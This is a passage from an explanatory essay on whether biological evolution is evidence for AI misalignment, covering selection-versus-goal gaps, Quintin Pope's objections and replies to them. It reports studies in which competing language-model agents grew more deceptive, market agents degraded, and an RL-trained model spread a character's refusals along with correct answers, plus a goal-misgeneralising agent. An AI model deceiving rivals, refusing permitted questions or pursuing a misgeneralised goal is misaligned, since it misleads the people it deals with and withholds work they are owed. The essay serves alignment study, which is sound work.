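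Later work has studied competition without this kind of training. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI agents bid against one another for contracts and revised their strategies after each round. Across 50 scenarios and six language models, they became more deceptive even where honest bids could still succeed. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) is better suited to isolating the effect of rivals, because each of its 12 models runs a business both alone and among competitors.

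*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) is the closest case to natural selection. Its agents received no reward function, no feedback and no description of how the market paid them. The market kept some agents and not others, and in one condition the population came to write less and answer less accurately, even though there was no badly written score to exploit. Without a score to consult, anyone who wanted to know what the market was selecting for would have to infer it from the results, as a biologist does.

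### What the argument from evolution needs

In the argument from evolution, the choice between count and share matters most for judging how badly things went. Cannell's optimism depends on counting eight billion humans, and TekhneMakre's reply depends on share. The argument's basic warning requires only a gap between what the process selected for and what the resulting system pursues, and few people plan their lives around either the number or the share of their gene copies. Sotala's view is a bigger problem for the argument, because if selection favoured a changing mixture of desires, there may be no gap. That problem doesn't arise in most AI training, where the engineers have chosen a score and can compare the system's behaviour with it.

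A gap of this kind can appear even when the reward involves no comparison. Barzdukas and colleagues taught a small language model to imitate two characters. Alice correctly answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B. Bob does the opposite. The questions are otherwise identical. After this preparation, the model answered as each character about half the time.

The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding each correct answer but not the use of either name. The model came to respond as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model still knew how to answer them. Alice's refusals had spread along with her correct answers, much as a harmful mutation can spread when it shares a bacterial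 genome with a helpful one.

In another version, the labels were years. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model's results on those tasks but not on tasks from 2026 or 2027, and after further training on 2026 tasks it still did badly on those from 2027. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built the two-sided characters into the model, so they have shown that such failures are possible but not that ordinary training produces them. That is about all an existence proof needs to show for the argument from evolution, and this one comes from AI training itself.

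### Pope's objection

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that the human example should carry no weight, because evolution works on two levels and AI training on one. Evolution changes genomes, which set up how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. A person's values then form as the brain learns over a lifetime. Pope estimates that a brain, at two updates a second, makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Gradient descent directly adjusts the network that will act.

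The exact match between the equations doesn't resolve this objection. The types whose shares change in biology are genomes, each of which still has to build a brain that learns, while in reinforcement learning they are the system's own answers.

Pope also denies that modern humans are an example of a system that behaved well in training and went wrong in a new environment. Nobody alive today learned their values on the ancestral savannah. A child who grows up with ice cream learns to like it because eating it activates the brain's reward circuits. Pope treats ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs with different data, so the difference between them is not evidence of how one trained system will behave when its surroundings change.

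Pope adds that evolution worked in ways no sensible developer would copy, and he compares drawing lessons from it to studying car safety at a company that used landmines as hubcaps. To reproduce humanity's sudden leap in ability for the same reasons, he argues, a developer would have to build an inner optimiser whose objective left out human values, give it billions of times more optimising power than the outer process, and let it run without supervision.

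Critics have objected to Pope's history as well as his logic. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls part of his account of evolution misleading. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that explaining one event in human history doesn't make all of evolution irrelevant, and that most arguments from similar cases would fail by that standard. This is a fair objection to Pope's claim that evolution provides no evidence, but it doesn't establish how much evidence evolution does provide.

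Commenters gave a better reply to another of Pope's posts, *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Pope argues there that people wouldn't have learned to seek out ice cream if eating it had never been rewarding, and he concludes "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". The commenters answered that engineers can reward or punish only what happens during training. Two goals may lead to the same behaviour on every training example but different behaviour later, and the system can't learn from the rewards which goal the engineers meant. The agent that learned to seek red things instead of doors, for example, never took a bad action in training.

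This reply applies directly to gradient descent and doesn't depend on evolution's two levels. But it leaves much of Pope's case unanswered. If the human gap came largely from a learning process that AI training doesn't share, its size is a poor guide to the size of the gap in AI systems. Another difference supports Pope. Ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could hardly have favoured brains that came to value it, whereas a language model may well have a concept of what people want while engineers are still training it. Against this, people did have related ideas, such as a large family or a powerful lineage, and only some people adopted those as goals.

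Pope regards learning within a human lifetime as a more informative comparison. A commenter on his other post went further, arguing that human values are themselves a departure from the brain's reward system, and that this has happened billions of times under slightly different conditions. That would still be a gap between a training signal and a learned goal, but with billions of cases to study, where evolution provides only one. The choice between share and count doesn't arise in these cases, because the pleasure a person gets from eating ice cream doesn't depend on how much other people eat.
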